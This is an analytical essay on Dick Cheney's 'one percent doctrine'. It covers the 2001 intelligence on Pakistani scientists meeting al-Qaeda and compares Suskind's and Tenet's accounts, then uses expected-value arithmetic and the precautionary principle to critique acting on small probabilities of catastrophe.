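# The one percent doctrine and acting on small probabilities of catastrophic attack

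## What did Cheney say, and what was he responding to?

The one percent doctrine is a rule that the American journalist Ron Suskind attributed to Dick Cheney, US vice president from 2001 to 2009. Under it, a government must respond to a one percent chance of a catastrophic attack as if it were a certainty. Suskind reported that Cheney stated the rule in November 2001, about two months after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington, during a CIA briefing on contacts between Osama bin Laden and retired Pakistani nuclear scientists. Suskind's 2006 book, *The One Percent Doctrine*, argued that the rule guided American policy for years afterward.

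The weapons at issue were weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. One common way to weigh such a danger is to calculate its expected loss, which is the size of the possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a bomb would kill 100,000 people and there is a one percent chance that it goes off, the expected loss is 1,000 deaths. That is enough to justify serious effort without pretending that the bomb is certain to go off, but Suskind's version of the rule goes further.

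### The meeting in Kandahar

Much of what the public knows about the intelligence comes from George Tenet, then the CIA's director. In his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007), he recalls that the consensus even after the September 11 attacks was "Guys in caves can't get WMD." There was evidence that al-Qaeda had sought a nuclear bomb for years, but none that it had made progress. In 1998 bin Laden had called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. In February 2001 a defector, Jamal al-Fadl, testified in a New York court that he had helped bin Laden try to buy uranium in Sudan as far back as 1993, and that al-Qaeda was willing to pay $1.5 million for it. Tenet doubts that anyone will ever know whether the offer was real or a swindle. The CIA also had fragmentary reports that bin Laden's emissaries had approached the network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani scientist who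 sold nuclear technology to several governments, and that Khan had turned them away.

The new element in 2001 was Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a Pakistani charity that said it did welfare work in Afghanistan. Its leaders included retired nuclear scientists, engineers and army officers. Its founder, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had been director for nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. According to the White House fact sheet *Day 100 of the War on Terrorism* (December 2001), Mahmood had also run the Khushab reactor, which produced enough plutonium for as many as two bombs a year, and had worked on Pakistan's early uranium enrichment. None of these posts involved designing a weapon. Tenet writes that many of Mahmood's former colleagues thought he was something of a madman. In 1987 Mahmood had published a book predicting that the world would end in nuclear fire. The other scientist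 involved, Abdul Majeed, was an expert in nuclear fuels.

Shortly before the September attacks, a friendly intelligence service came across information that UTN hoped to help al-Qaeda build chemical, biological and nuclear programmes. The CIA asked other governments about UTN, including some that were not friendly to Washington. Ben Bonk, deputy chief of the agency's counter-terrorism centre, met secretly with Musa Kusa, the head of Libyan intelligence, and asked if he had heard of UTN. Kusa replied that "they tried to sell us a nuclear weapon" and that Libya had refused. Tenet found this credible because the CIA knew that Libya was already buying from Khan and didn't need a second supplier. But another service had reported only an offer of expertise, and nothing else in Tenet's account suggests that UTN ever had a weapon to sell.

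The most important report reached the CIA from a Western intelligence service in the autumn. A source had told the service that in August 2001, weeks before the attacks, Mahmood and Majeed sat around a campfire in Afghanistan with bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, and discussed how al-Qaeda should build a nuclear device. (Suskind places the meeting in Kandahar.) Pakistan questioned UTN's leaders at the CIA's request, apparently starting on 23 October. That date comes from *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* (2010), a chronology by Mowatt-Larssen, the officer who led the American inquiry into al-Qaeda's weapons efforts. The questioning achieved little at first. The interrogators treated the men as national figures and let them go home each day, and the men denied everything.

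### The briefing

By late November Tenet had concluded that Pakistan would probably not act unless the president intervened. He briefed George W. Bush, Cheney and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, bringing Rolf Mowatt-Larssen and an analyst whom the memoir calls Kevin K. Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon. The analyst replied that on a traditional assessment it probably did not, but added, "I can't assure you they don't."

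That answer left room for two kinds of mistake. Officials could judge a threat real when it wasn't (a false positive), or judge a real threat absent or too small to matter (a false negative). The American assessment before September 2001 that terrorists were not working on strategic WMD was a false negative. Tenet calls it simply wrong, and the analyst could not rule out that "probably not" was the same kind of mistake. In Tenet's telling, Cheney then said that if the chance of an al-Qaeda bomb was even one percent, "you have to pursue it as if it were true."

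Suskind read out the best-known version in PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, a television interview about his book. In it, Cheney says that if there is even a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists are helping al-Qaeda towards a nuclear bomb, "we have to treat it as a certainty" when choosing the response. After a pause he adds, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence." In the excerpt Time ran in 2006, Cheney speaks beforehand of a "low-probability, high-impact event" that the country has to deal with in some way it has not yet defined.

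The differences matter. Tenet's version concerns a one percent chance that al-Qaeda already has a bomb, while Suskind's concerns a one percent chance that scientists are helping al-Qaeda get one. The versions also differ on what officials should do. Officials who "pursue" a report as if it were true, as in Tenet's version, investigate it and may well find that it is false. Treating the report as a certainty "in terms of our response", as in Suskind's, could mean either investigating it or bombing someone.

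Suskind read the rule broadly. He told The American Prospect in 2006 that it separated analysis from action and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. Tenet thinks people have misinterpreted Cheney. He is sure that Cheney did not want officials to ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat to national security. But Tenet largely agrees with Cheney about WMD in the hands of terrorists. In that case, he writes, conventional risk assessments no longer applied, and the government had to rule out any possibility of the terrorists' success. Tenet's reading narrows the rule's scope considerably but makes it hardly any milder within that scope.

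### How good is the evidence for the words?

Suskind did not say in either interview who had given him the quotation. Commonweal's review observed that the book shows events through Tenet's eyes, and the natural guess is that Tenet or someone close to him was a source. When the Prospect's interviewer asked whether he sympathized with Tenet, Suskind said that he had no personal allegiance to him, but that he thought the White House had heaped blame on the CIA, for Iraq and other things, and accepted none itself. Columbia Journalism Review complained of "corny recreated conversation" in the published excerpt, though it found the revelations stunning. People who reconstruct dialogue from memory several years later are unlikely to get every word right.

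Tenet attended the UTN briefing, so his memoir is the best available check on Suskind's account. It confirms that Cheney mentioned a one percent chance there, and that he was talking about al-Qaeda and nuclear weapons. This confirmation is weaker if Tenet was also a source for Suskind, because both accounts would then rest on one witness. Tenet may also have had reasons to soften the remark, since by 2007 critics were using it as an accusation and he had agreed with Cheney at the time.

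The accounts disagree on smaller details. Suskind writes that Tenet briefed Cheney and Rice, while Tenet says the president was there too. Tenet's own dates are inconsistent, since he places the campfire report in the autumn of 2001 but says a few lines later that the September attacks came after it. Mowatt-Larssen, who was at the briefing, mentions the trip to Pakistan that followed it under his entry for 23 October, a month earlier than Tenet's date. These discrepancies show how loosely the participants remembered the order of events, but they don't affect the remark itself.

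Former officials also disputed other parts of Suskind's book when it appeared. Richard Clarke, the former White House counter-terrorism chief, was sceptical of its story that al-Zawahiri had called off a cyanide attack on the New York subway. Tenet later told much the same story in his memoir, which could be corroboration or could mean that both books relied on the same source. Mowatt-Larssen, who took part in the events, cites Suskind's book alongside Tenet's in his chronology for one detail of Mahmood's confession, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought Suskind had invented his account.

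Cheney made no well-known statement either way. His biographer Steve Hayes recalled two weeks after Cheney's death, on the interview programme Conversations with Bill Kristol (2025), that Cheney gave few interviews in office. It seems safe to say that Cheney used the phrase "one percent" and that nobody can now recover the exact verb.

Cheney died in November 2025, at 84, and appraisals of him focused on his broader record. Hayes called him "sort of the intellectual architect" of the American response to the September 11 attacks. *Dick Cheney, former Vice President and trailblazer of 'unitary executive theory,' dies* (Woodward and Lichtenberg, 2025) described him as a leading advocate for invading Iraq, and *Cheney shaped US like no other VP. Until he didn't* (Tandon, 2025) described him as an advocate of pre-emptive war. Suskind published an essay in the New York Times that, according to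 AlterNet, treated Cheney as an example of runaway executive power.

Tandon's term needs some care because everyday usage doesn't distinguish between pre-emptive and preventive war. A pre-emptive war is meant to forestall an imminent enemy attack, while a preventive war is meant to remove a threat that is not imminent but might grow. The argument over Iraq is largely about which kind of war it was. Cheney's remark, however, accompanied a response in November 2001 that was neither kind of war.

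### What the United States did about the scientists

Bush told Tenet to fly to Pakistan the next day. Tenet went with Mowatt-Larssen and the analyst, and told Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president, about the campfire meeting. Musharraf first replied that these were "men hiding in caves" and that his experts had assured him a bomb was beyond them. Tenet knew that one of those experts was A. Q. Khan, but said nothing about it. He asked Musharraf to investigate UTN harder, to look into certain elements of the Pakistani military and intelligence services, and to take an inventory of the country's nuclear material. Musharraf agreed, and the Americans left after less than a day in Pakistan.

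This time the questioning was serious. American experts took part and gave UTN's key members polygraph tests, and confessions followed. Mahmood confirmed the August meeting and admitted giving al-Qaeda's leaders a rough, hand-drawn bomb design. He said he had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb, and that bin Laden had answered, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood did not know if the question was hypothetical. The White House's fact sheet attributes the line to an associate of bin Laden's and presents it as a claim to possess nuclear material. Someone from al-Qaeda had also shown the visitors a canister that may or may not have held something radioactive.

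The CIA, the FBI and dozens of foreign services then spent months following leads. Tenet concluded that they appeared to have disrupted UTN in the early stages of its dealings with al-Qaeda, and had proved a negative "as best as one can do so."

On 20 December 2001 Bush froze the assets of UTN and three of its directors, including Mahmood and Majeed. According to the State Department bulletin *Bush Orders Freeze on Additional Terrorist Assets* (International Information Programs, 2001), he told reporters that the group, which claimed to serve the hungry of Afghanistan, had given al-Qaeda information about nuclear weapons. Searches of UTN's offices in Kabul had turned up papers on basic nuclear physics and a plan to kidnap an American attaché. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, argued in *Remarks on New Terrorist Financing Designations* that such orders disrupt the channels terrorists use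 to move money and communicate. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Washington saw the step as largely symbolic because UTN had no assets in the United States to freeze.

Whether Cheney's one percent was a false positive depends on whether one uses Suskind's or Tenet's version of his sentence. The claim in Suskind's version, that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda with nuclear weapons, was true by the White House's own account, though their help, a sketch and a talk about infrastructure, fell far short of a bomb. The claim in Tenet's version, that al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, was false as far as anyone has been able to establish. Mowatt-Larssen, who takes the threat more seriously than most, still calls it extremely difficult to acquire a working bomb or steal enough material for one.

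Investigators found more evidence of biological and chemical weapons work than of nuclear work. In December 2001 a CIA analyst uncovered signs of an anthrax programme that al-Zawahiri had been running since 1999, with a laboratory in Kandahar, and arrests followed in several countries. Harmouch (2026), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, lists what American forces found in al-Qaeda's Afghan compounds: plans for making mustard gas and the nerve agents sarin and VX, working laboratories, and videotapes of cyanide experiments. Harmouch argues that these finds ended the idea that al-Qaeda's interest was merely theoretical. They vindicate Tenet's decision to investigate, but they are not evidence that the nuclear danger was larger than the analyst had said.

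All of this was small compared with an invasion. The pressure fell on one organisation and a handful of men, and the response took a flight, a team of examiners, months of detective work and whatever goodwill Bush used up with Musharraf. In the same period, foreign services passed on unsubstantiated rumours that a small nuclear device was on its way to New York, and the Department of Energy quietly sent detection equipment to the city, which was also a small step. If the campfire report had been false, some retired scientists would have been held in custody for nothing. That would have been a real harm, but Pakistan could have released them and Washington could have lifted the sanctions. Ordinary expected-loss reasoning justifies a response of this size whether the chance is one percent or thirty, so nobody in the room needed a new doctrine to send Tenet to Pakistan.

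## What does it mean to treat a one percent chance as a certainty?

For a response as cheap as Tenet's flight to Pakistan, it hardly matters what Cheney meant. It matters a great deal when the response is expensive or deadly, and people who quote the remark have taken it in at least four ways:

- On the literal reading, officials choose the response that would be right if the threat were 100 percent certain.
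- On the stakes reading, a nuclear attack would be so terrible that a one percent chance of one is reason enough to act.
- On the suspicion reading, officials may act before the evidence shows that the threat is more likely real than not.
- On the investigation reading, officials follow up every such lead as hard as they would if they believed it.

Suskind's version of Cheney's words strongly supports the literal reading. In it, Cheney says "treat it as a certainty", and Suskind summed up the passage for PBS NewsHour as "act as if it's a certainty." The qualification "in terms of our response" means that an official can still believe the scientists are almost certainly not building a bomb, as long as he acts as he would if he were sure they were.

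The stakes reading rests on what Cheney says just before, about a "low-probability, high-impact event". In Suskind's book he also says he is "frankly not sure how we engage", which sounds more like thinking aloud than laying down a formula. People who see some sense in the rule usually have the stakes reading in mind. In *Applying the "One Percent Doctrine" in a Vacuum*, a post on Glenn Greenwald's blog, Anonymous Liberal (2006) found "nothing particularly crazy" in the doctrine, because rational people weigh how grave a threat is as well as how likely. Thomas Friedman went further in *Going Cheney on climate* (2009), a column in the Cayman Compass, and recommended applying Cheney's instinct to global warming. He wrote that he would "buy insurance" against even a one percent chance of something irreversible and potentially catastrophic.

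Insurance shows the difference between the stakes reading and the literal one. If a $300,000 house has a one percent chance of burning down this year, fair cover costs about $3,000 plus the insurer's margin. An owner who treated the fire as certain would be willing to pay almost $300,000 for the same policy. Friedman's insurance buyer follows the stakes reading and would soon go bankrupt if they followed the literal one.

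The suspicion reading is based on Cheney's dismissal of "a preponderance of evidence," the standard of proof in American civil courts, which means more likely than not. It is normal to act on less than that. A head teacher will empty a school over a bomb threat that is probably a hoax. But the suspicion reading covers only when officials may act, not how much they may do. Suskind filled that gap in the broadest way, writing that the bar for evidence was now so low that "the word itself almost didn't apply." He also described the triggering condition in different ways. In The American Prospect's *Doctrinal Errors* he paraphrased it as terrorists having been given WMD, and in the book as any one percent chance of terrorists getting such a weapon, which he said had existed for some time. Under the book's wording, the condition was met before anyone heard of the campfire meeting, and would still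 have been met whatever the CIA learned in Pakistan.

The last reading, investigation, depends on Tenet's verb, "pursue". It fits what the United States did about the scientists but fits Suskind's wording badly, because investigation is a kind of analysis and Cheney, in Suskind's account, says that "it's not about our analysis". The four readings are different ideas rather than stronger and weaker versions of one, since the literal reading and the investigation reading can imply opposite responses to the same report.

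### The arithmetic

Four quantities are enough to compare the readings. Let *p* be the probability that the attack happens if the government does nothing, and *L* the loss if the attack happens. Let *r* be the fraction by which a response cuts *p*, so that *r* = 0.5 means the response halves it. Let *H* be the total harm the response does, in the same units as *L*, including any new dangers it creates, which Stern and Wiener (2006) call countervailing risks in *Precaution Against Terrorism*.

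If the government does nothing, the expected loss is *p·L*. If it responds, the expected loss is *p*·(1 − *r*)·*L*, plus *H*. Responding is better when the reduction is larger than the harm:

*p·r·L > H*

Dividing both sides by *r·L* gives the break-even probability, above which the response prevents more expected harm than it causes:

*p\* = H / (r·L)*

An official who follows the literal rule checks that *p* is at least one percent and from then on puts 1 in its place. The test becomes:

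*r·L > H*

Suppose an attack has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, and a response would cut the risk by a fraction *r*. The true benefit of the response is *p·r·L*, but an official who treats the attack as certain values it at *r·L*, which overstates the benefit by a factor of 1/*p*. That is a hundredfold at one percent and only twofold at 50 percent, so the error is greatest at the low probabilities the rule is meant for.

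Suppose an attack would kill 500,000 people, and a military response would halve the chance of it but kill 10,000. If the probability of attack is one percent, the response saves 0.01 × 0.5 × 500,000 = 2,500 expected lives and kills four times as many people. It breaks even at a probability of 10,000 / 250,000, or four percent. Someone who follows the doctrine literally treats the attack as certain, counts 250,000 lives saved, and goes ahead. A much milder response that worked equally well but killed 100 people would be easily justified at the same one percent probability.

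| Response | Lives it costs (*H*) | Expected lives saved at *p* = 1% | Lives saved on the literal rule | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 10,000 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 4% |
| Cheap | 100 | 2,500 | 250,000 | 0.04% |

In this example, the literal rule and ordinary expected value both favor any response that would cause fewer than 2,500 deaths and reject any that would cause more than 250,000, so the literal rule makes no difference to precautions that do little harm, which are worth taking anyway. Between those figures, the literal rule permits responses that expected value rejects, and these do up to a hundred times as much harm as the threat can justify.

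Treating a one percent chance as a certainty also distorts the choice between responses. Suppose a police operation would cut the chance of attack by 30 percent and lead to 100 deaths, while the military option still cuts it by half and leads to 10,000. At a one percent chance of attack, the police operation saves 1,400 lives on balance and the military option loses 7,500. Someone who follows the doctrine literally would calculate a net saving of 149,900 lives for the police operation and 240,000 for the military option, and so choose the military option. The doctrine inflates the benefits so much that differences in the deaths caused by each response hardly affect the comparison, which tends to favor the most drastic measure.

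The stakes reading still holds, but only conditionally. A one percent chance can justify the costly response if the loss is big enough, which with these figures means more than two million deaths. Someone has to do that calculation, though, and it may show that the response isn't justified.

John Mueller and Mark Stewart, a political scientist and an engineer, have done it with real budgets. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use the same four variables and work backwards to the number of attacks that would have to be coming for the money to be well spent. They put the rise in yearly American spending on domestic counter-terrorism after 2001 at $75 billion, and the loss from a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Station in New York at $5 trillion. If the extra spending halves the risk, it breaks even on that bomb alone when the chance of one is three percent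 a year. At one percent a year it buys $25 billion of protection for $75 billion. The FBI's counter-terrorism work, on the other hand, cost about $3 billion a year, and Mueller and Stewart generously assume that it cuts the risk by 90 percent. On those figures it breaks even at less than a tenth of one percent. Cheney's one percent would justify the FBI fifteen times over and would not justify the larger increase. (The increase also protects against smaller attacks, so a full verdict has to add those in. Mueller and Stewart still think that it was too large.)

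Taken literally, the doctrine still counts the costs of a response, because *H* remains in the inequality. A literal follower would refuse to kill 300,000 people to halve the chance of losing 500,000. But few responses are harmful enough to fail his test, so in practice the result is not very different from ignoring costs, which critics often accuse the doctrine of doing. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes imagining the worst outcome "and then acting as if it were a certainty". Evans (2012), in *Nightmare Scenario*, applies this criticism to Cheney and objects that such thinking is "only half of the cost/benefit equation". The objection is slightly unfair to the literal rule, but it is fair to Cheney's quoted words, which don't mention costs.

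### Where the literal rule breaks down

Treating a one percent chance as a certainty exaggerates it a hundredfold. That error is a matter of degree, and someone who fears nuclear terrorism enough might accept it for the sake of safety. The rule also has logical faults, which are harder to accept because some of them make it useless even to a person who cares only about preventing the attack.

The literal rule creates a jump at one percent. Suppose the CIA raises its estimate from 0.9 to 1.1 percent. In the worked example, the expected saving rises from 2,250 lives to 2,750, which should make officials slightly more willing to act. Under the literal rule, the figure jumps to 250,000, and a further rise from 1.1 to 90 percent changes nothing. Cheney didn't say what to do below one percent, but officials who ignore smaller chances will make the opposite mistake. The mathematician John Allen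 Paulos, who criticised the doctrine in his ABC News column *Who's Counting*, accepts this. He notes that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a one percent chance of catching (Paulos 2006). The economist Gernot Wagner gives a more extreme case in *When dealing with global warming, the size of the risk matters*. An asteroid ten kilometres wide hits the Earth once in 50 to 100 million years, and he would still spend the two or three billion dollars needed to test a way of deflecting one. Wagner thinks Cheney was wrong to equate one percent with certainty and would have been just as wrong to equate it with zero.

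Thresholds can still be useful. Governments set speed limits without working out each driver's risk, and officials in November 2001 were short of time. *Worst Case Scenario Thinking in a Dangerous World*, a blog essay, defends "treat it as certain" as "a crude but legible heuristic" for cases where the loss would be ruinous. It argues that officials seldom have a single probability but rather a range of defensible estimates, and that an estimate pointing to ruin should weigh more than the reassuring ones.

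I think this is the best defence of the rule's form, but it doesn't justify treating a small chance as a certainty. If the defensible estimates run from 0.1 to five percent, a cautious official should plan for five percent, and at that probability even the costly response in the example is just worth it. But nobody has offered an estimate of 100 percent. There is also no reason to use one cut-off for every response, since the break-even probabilities in the example are four percent and 0.04 percent. "One percent" was very likely only a figure of speech for a small but real chance, as a defender may say. In that case the remark amounts to the stakes reading, and the word "certainty" adds nothing to it.

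The second fault is that officials can no longer use likelihood to decide which threat to deal with first. Anonymous Liberal argues that resources are too limited for anyone to treat every low-probability threat as certain. In a 2008 essay for the London Review of Books, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron describes what happens when people try. He recounts how American officials came to suspect that al-Qaeda was hiding the coordinates of targets inside digital images. Soldiers flooded Grand Central Station at various times in 2003, but the suspicion turned out to have almost no basis. Waldron compares the security services to the mathematician John Nash, who during his illness saw coded threats everywhere and had "no way of ordering priorities".

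According to Mueller and Stewart, the FBI was following up more than 5,000 terrorism tips a day. If one in a hundred had been real, there would have been 50 new plots daily, but they count only 54 cases of Islamist terrorism in the United States in the twelve years after September 2001. Most tips must have had far less than a one percent chance of being real, though this is much easier to see from the total than from any single tip. Paulos's main worry about the doctrine in international conflicts is that people will misjudge a huge number of threats as reaching one percent, and that military action is "terrible and irrevocable".

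An official who follows the doctrine literally can still rank threats by their potential losses, but this order can be backwards. A one percent chance of 500,000 deaths has an expected loss of 5,000 deaths, while a 60 percent chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected loss of 60,000. If the official treats both attacks as certain, he will deal with the 500,000-death threat first, even though its expected loss is smaller.

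Restricting the rule to terrorists with WMD, as Tenet does, is not enough to fix this. If a reliable report said that al-Qaeda had hidden one nuclear bomb in one of a hundred cities, with no clue as to which, each city would have a one percent chance of being the place. Someone who followed the rule literally would have to treat the bomb as certain to be in every one of the hundred cities. If it would kill 500,000 people in any of them, he would calculate that completely evacuating all hundred would save 50 million lives, even though he knows the bomb can kill only 500,000.

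### When the response might cause the attack

The rule can also require contradictory actions. Suppose a raid on a suspected weapons laboratory would halve a one percent chance of an attack that kills 500,000 people. Suppose the raid also has a one percent chance of provoking an equally deadly attack, because the group might have a weapon elsewhere and use it in revenge. Both dangers meet the one percent condition, so officials must raid the laboratory if they treat the original threat as certain, but must leave it alone if they treat the provoked attack as certain.

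An expected-value calculation settles the matter using the probabilities that the literal rule discards. In expectation, the raid would save 2,500 lives but cause 5,000 deaths, so it is a bad idea. If the chance of provocation were 0.2 percent, the expected deaths would fall to 1,000 and the raid would be a good idea, as long as it did no other serious harm.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein found the same defect in strong versions of the precautionary principle, a family of rules under which uncertainty about a serious harm is no reason to delay acting against it. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that these versions are "literally paralyzing" because they forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between. In practice governments are seldom paralysed. Ilya Somin, a law professor quoted in *Somin and Lambert on the Responsible Use of the Precautionary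 Principle*, says this is because people tend to apply precaution to the danger they want to prevent and largely ignore the dangers that their own policies create. He gives Cheney as an example.

Limiting the rule to enemy plots would exclude many side effects, but not the provoked attack, which is also an enemy plot, with the same weapon and the same number of dead. A defender could instead propose choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. That is a respectable rule for some decisions under uncertainty, but it doesn't help here because the worst outcome is the same either way. The remaining option is to treat the threat as certain and weigh the provocation at its real probability. This produces an answer only because the defender has decided in advance to favour action, and Cheney's sentence contains no argument for doing so.

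### Why investigate at all?

The last fault is that someone who follows the doctrine literally has no use for further evidence once the estimate passes one percent. Evidence might raise it to 5, 50 or 90 percent, but he is already acting as if it were 100. The programmer Charles Petzold made this criticism in *Summer Reading* (2006), soon after Suskind's book came out. He observes that any hunch has some chance of being right, so a hunch is enough to meet the condition, and further research is then superfluous. Kevin Drum's review in the Washington Monthly makes a more political criticism. Drum says that the Bush administration had obviously not treated every one percent threat as certain, and that the doctrine's real function was as "a justification for ignoring unwanted analysis". If nearly anything has a one percent chance of happening, officials can take action whenever they like.

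Drum's claim about motive is difficult to prove, but an example shows what an official gives up by following the rule. Suppose again that the response takes 10,000 lives, and that investigators can find out for certain whether the plot is real in time to stop it. Acting at once loses an expected 7,500 lives on balance. If the government investigates first, it responds only in the one case in a hundred where the plot exists. It then saves 240,000 lives on balance, which is an expected gain of 2,400. Investigating therefore saves an expected 9,900 more lives than acting at once. An official who follows the rule literally sees no value in investigating, because he thinks he already knows what the investigators will find.

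The literal and investigation readings give different advice here. When the chance of an attack is one percent and the response being considered has serious drawbacks, the best thing an official can do is find out more. Tenet's "pursue it as if it were true" is then good advice, but Suskind's "treat it as a certainty", taken literally, makes the pursuit pointless. Paulos gives a medical example of the same mistake. A doctor whose patient has had a sore throat and fatigue for months puts the chance of cancer at one percent and orders chemotherapy, reasoning that further tests would take too long.

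The serious objection to investigating first is that tests sometimes take too long. The September 11 attacks came without a specific warning, and an official who waits for certainty about a nuclear bomb may not have it until the bomb explodes. But the calculation can include the harm from delay. If waiting for the investigators made the response only half as effective, investigating first would still save an expected 1,150 lives in the example, compared with a loss of 7,500 from acting at once. The advantage disappears only when delay destroys nearly all of the response's value, and even then an official should compare acting now with not acting at all.

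A defender can also point out that the government can act while it investigates, and stop if the estimate falls below one percent. This works quite well for freezing assets or detaining two scientists, but not for an invasion, which nobody can undo. Stopping would also require investigators to become more than 99 percent sure that the threat was absent, which in intelligence work comes close to proving a negative. The Soufan Center's *The Value of an Analytic Imagination* says of the fear behind one-percent thinking that "there is no easy way to walk back from that position."

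### The bar and the ticking bomb

The most disturbing examples from the rule's critics involve moral permissions that depend on knowing the facts. Paulos imagines a young man in a bar who gets a hard stare from a stranger. He thinks there is at least a one percent chance that the stranger will shoot him, so he follows Cheney's principle and shoots first, in "self-defense". His supposed right to shoot comes from the ordinary belief that a person may kill someone who is about to kill him, not from arithmetic. One life is at stake on each side, so even a literal follower of *r·L > H* would find no gain in shooting. Treating a one percent chance as a certainty extends the permission from one real attacker to a hundred strangers, 99 of whom meant no harm.

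Waldron's argument about torture has the same structure. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for the "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear device is hidden in a city and will reveal it only under torture. Waldron objects that such cases are mostly imaginary, because interrogators would have to know that the bomb exists, that this man knows where it is, and that they can reach it in time if he talks. If each of those had a 22 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all three being true would be about one percent, which is enough under Cheney's rule. Waldron concludes that "The One Per Cent Doctrine justifies torture," because anyone who accepts that torture is justified when the facts are certain, and that officials must respond to a small chance as they would to a certainty, has to accept torture on a small chance.

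The argument is valid, so a defender has to reject one of its premises. Replying that Cheney was talking only about terrorists and nuclear weapons doesn't help, because the ticking bomb case involves both. Replying that torture rarely works doesn't help either. If torture had one chance in a thousand of revealing the bomb in time, and the bomb would kill 500,000 people, the literal follower would weigh an expected 500 lives saved against the suffering of one man.

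Correcting the probability isn't enough, because even a one percent chance can seem to justify extreme measures. The philosopher David Luban made this point in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* (2005), before Cheney's remark became public. He asks whether one chance in a hundred that a prisoner knows something important would "suffice to land him on the waterboard." A one percent chance of saving a thousand lives amounts to ten lives in expectation, so Luban asks whether interrogators may torture up to nine people for it. Treating the chance as a certainty would raise that limit to 999, but an ordinary expected-value calculation already allows nine.

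In Luban's closest real case, the Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker in 1995 and extracted information that stopped an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners. But they had tortured him for weeks and nearly killed him before they knew of any such plot. Luban argues that the plot can't have justified their decision, since the police didn't know about it when they made it. A strict expected-value reasoner would answer that the decision should be judged by the probability they could reasonably have assigned to a plot at the time, and might still approve if the stakes were high enough. That is why Luban rejects the idea that weighing harms against benefits should settle the question alone.

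One way to defend Cheney's rule against Waldron's objection is to limit it, so that officials treat the threat as certain but choose only among responses that are permissible whatever the numbers. Waldron would rather give up the other premise, and says that some people refuse to discuss ticking bombs at all partly because reasoning like Cheney's is dangerous. Either change blocks the conclusion, but neither appears in the words that Suskind or Tenet recorded. Waldron mentions the torture of two captured al-Qaeda leaders, Khalid Sheikh Mohammed and Abu Zubaydah, but his argument is about what the rule would permit, and he names no official who used it to justify waterboarding.

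## Is it the precautionary principle applied to terrorism?

The precautionary principle grew out of disputes about pollution, food and the climate, where scientists often cannot prove a danger until it has caused damage. Stern and Wiener argued in 2006 that the Bush administration had adopted it against terrorism while rejecting it for the environment. Whether they are right depends on the version of the principle, because the precaution required ranges from very little to a great deal.

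At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls this a weak version of the precautionary principle and thinks no reasonable person could object to it. People buy smoke alarms without proof that a fire is coming. But the Rio wording doesn't oblige a government to act, and the word "cost-effective" lets officials decide that a measure isn't worth it.

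The strong versions of the principle require precautions. Under the United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982, an activity should not go ahead if nobody fully understands the harm it might do. The Wingspread Declaration, written by environmentalists in 1998, called for precautions even where scientists had not established cause and effect, and put the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. It also left out Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage. As Sunstein defines the strong version, a minimally plausible risk is enough to create a presumption in favour of strict controls, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost.

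Read literally, Cheney's rule works much like the strong precautionary principle. A one percent chance is enough to trigger it, and the threat is then treated as certain, much as the principle presumes that a product is dangerous. But a manufacturer can overcome that presumption by proving that its product is safe, and Cheney didn't say how a suspect could clear itself.

### Bush's strategy and Blair's speech

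Bush published a new National Security Strategy in September 2002. PBS (2002) reported that it put fighting terrorism ahead of deterrence and containment, the Cold War policies of threatening retaliation and limiting an enemy's expansion. Its chapter on weapons of mass destruction, the White House's *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, opens with Bush's warning that such weapons could give "even weak states and small groups" catastrophic power. According to the central passage, reprinted in Macmillan's *Reading the American Past*, a greater threat makes inaction riskier and strengthens the case for anticipatory action, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack."

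Stern and Wiener compare this with what environmentalists were writing and find the same reasoning in nearly the same words. Bush said in 2002, "If we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long." That year Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that people who smell smoke don't wait until the house is burning down.

The Strategy is somewhat milder than this comparison suggests. Its central passage is about not knowing when and where an enemy will attack, which is less uncertain than not knowing whether he has any weapons. It also promises that the United States will not use force against every emerging threat, and warns other nations not to use pre-emption as a pretext for aggression. The formal doctrine was new, but Brookings' *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* points out that the practice and the quarrel over it were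 older. The administration stretched the idea when it argued for war with Iraq, where the existence of the weapons was in doubt. Bush claimed "clear evidence of peril" but added that the country could not wait for final proof.

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, made the fullest precautionary case for the Iraq war in March 2004, in his constituency of Sedgefield. Nearly a year of searching had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. In *This may be the law, but should it be?*, Blair (2004) called his opponents' position rational and accepted that without the war Saddam Hussein might never have used such weapons and terrorists might never have obtained them. "But do we want to take the risk?" he asked. He argued that the September 11 attacks had changed "the balance of risk" between confronting the Iraqi threat and trying to contain it, though they had not created the threat.

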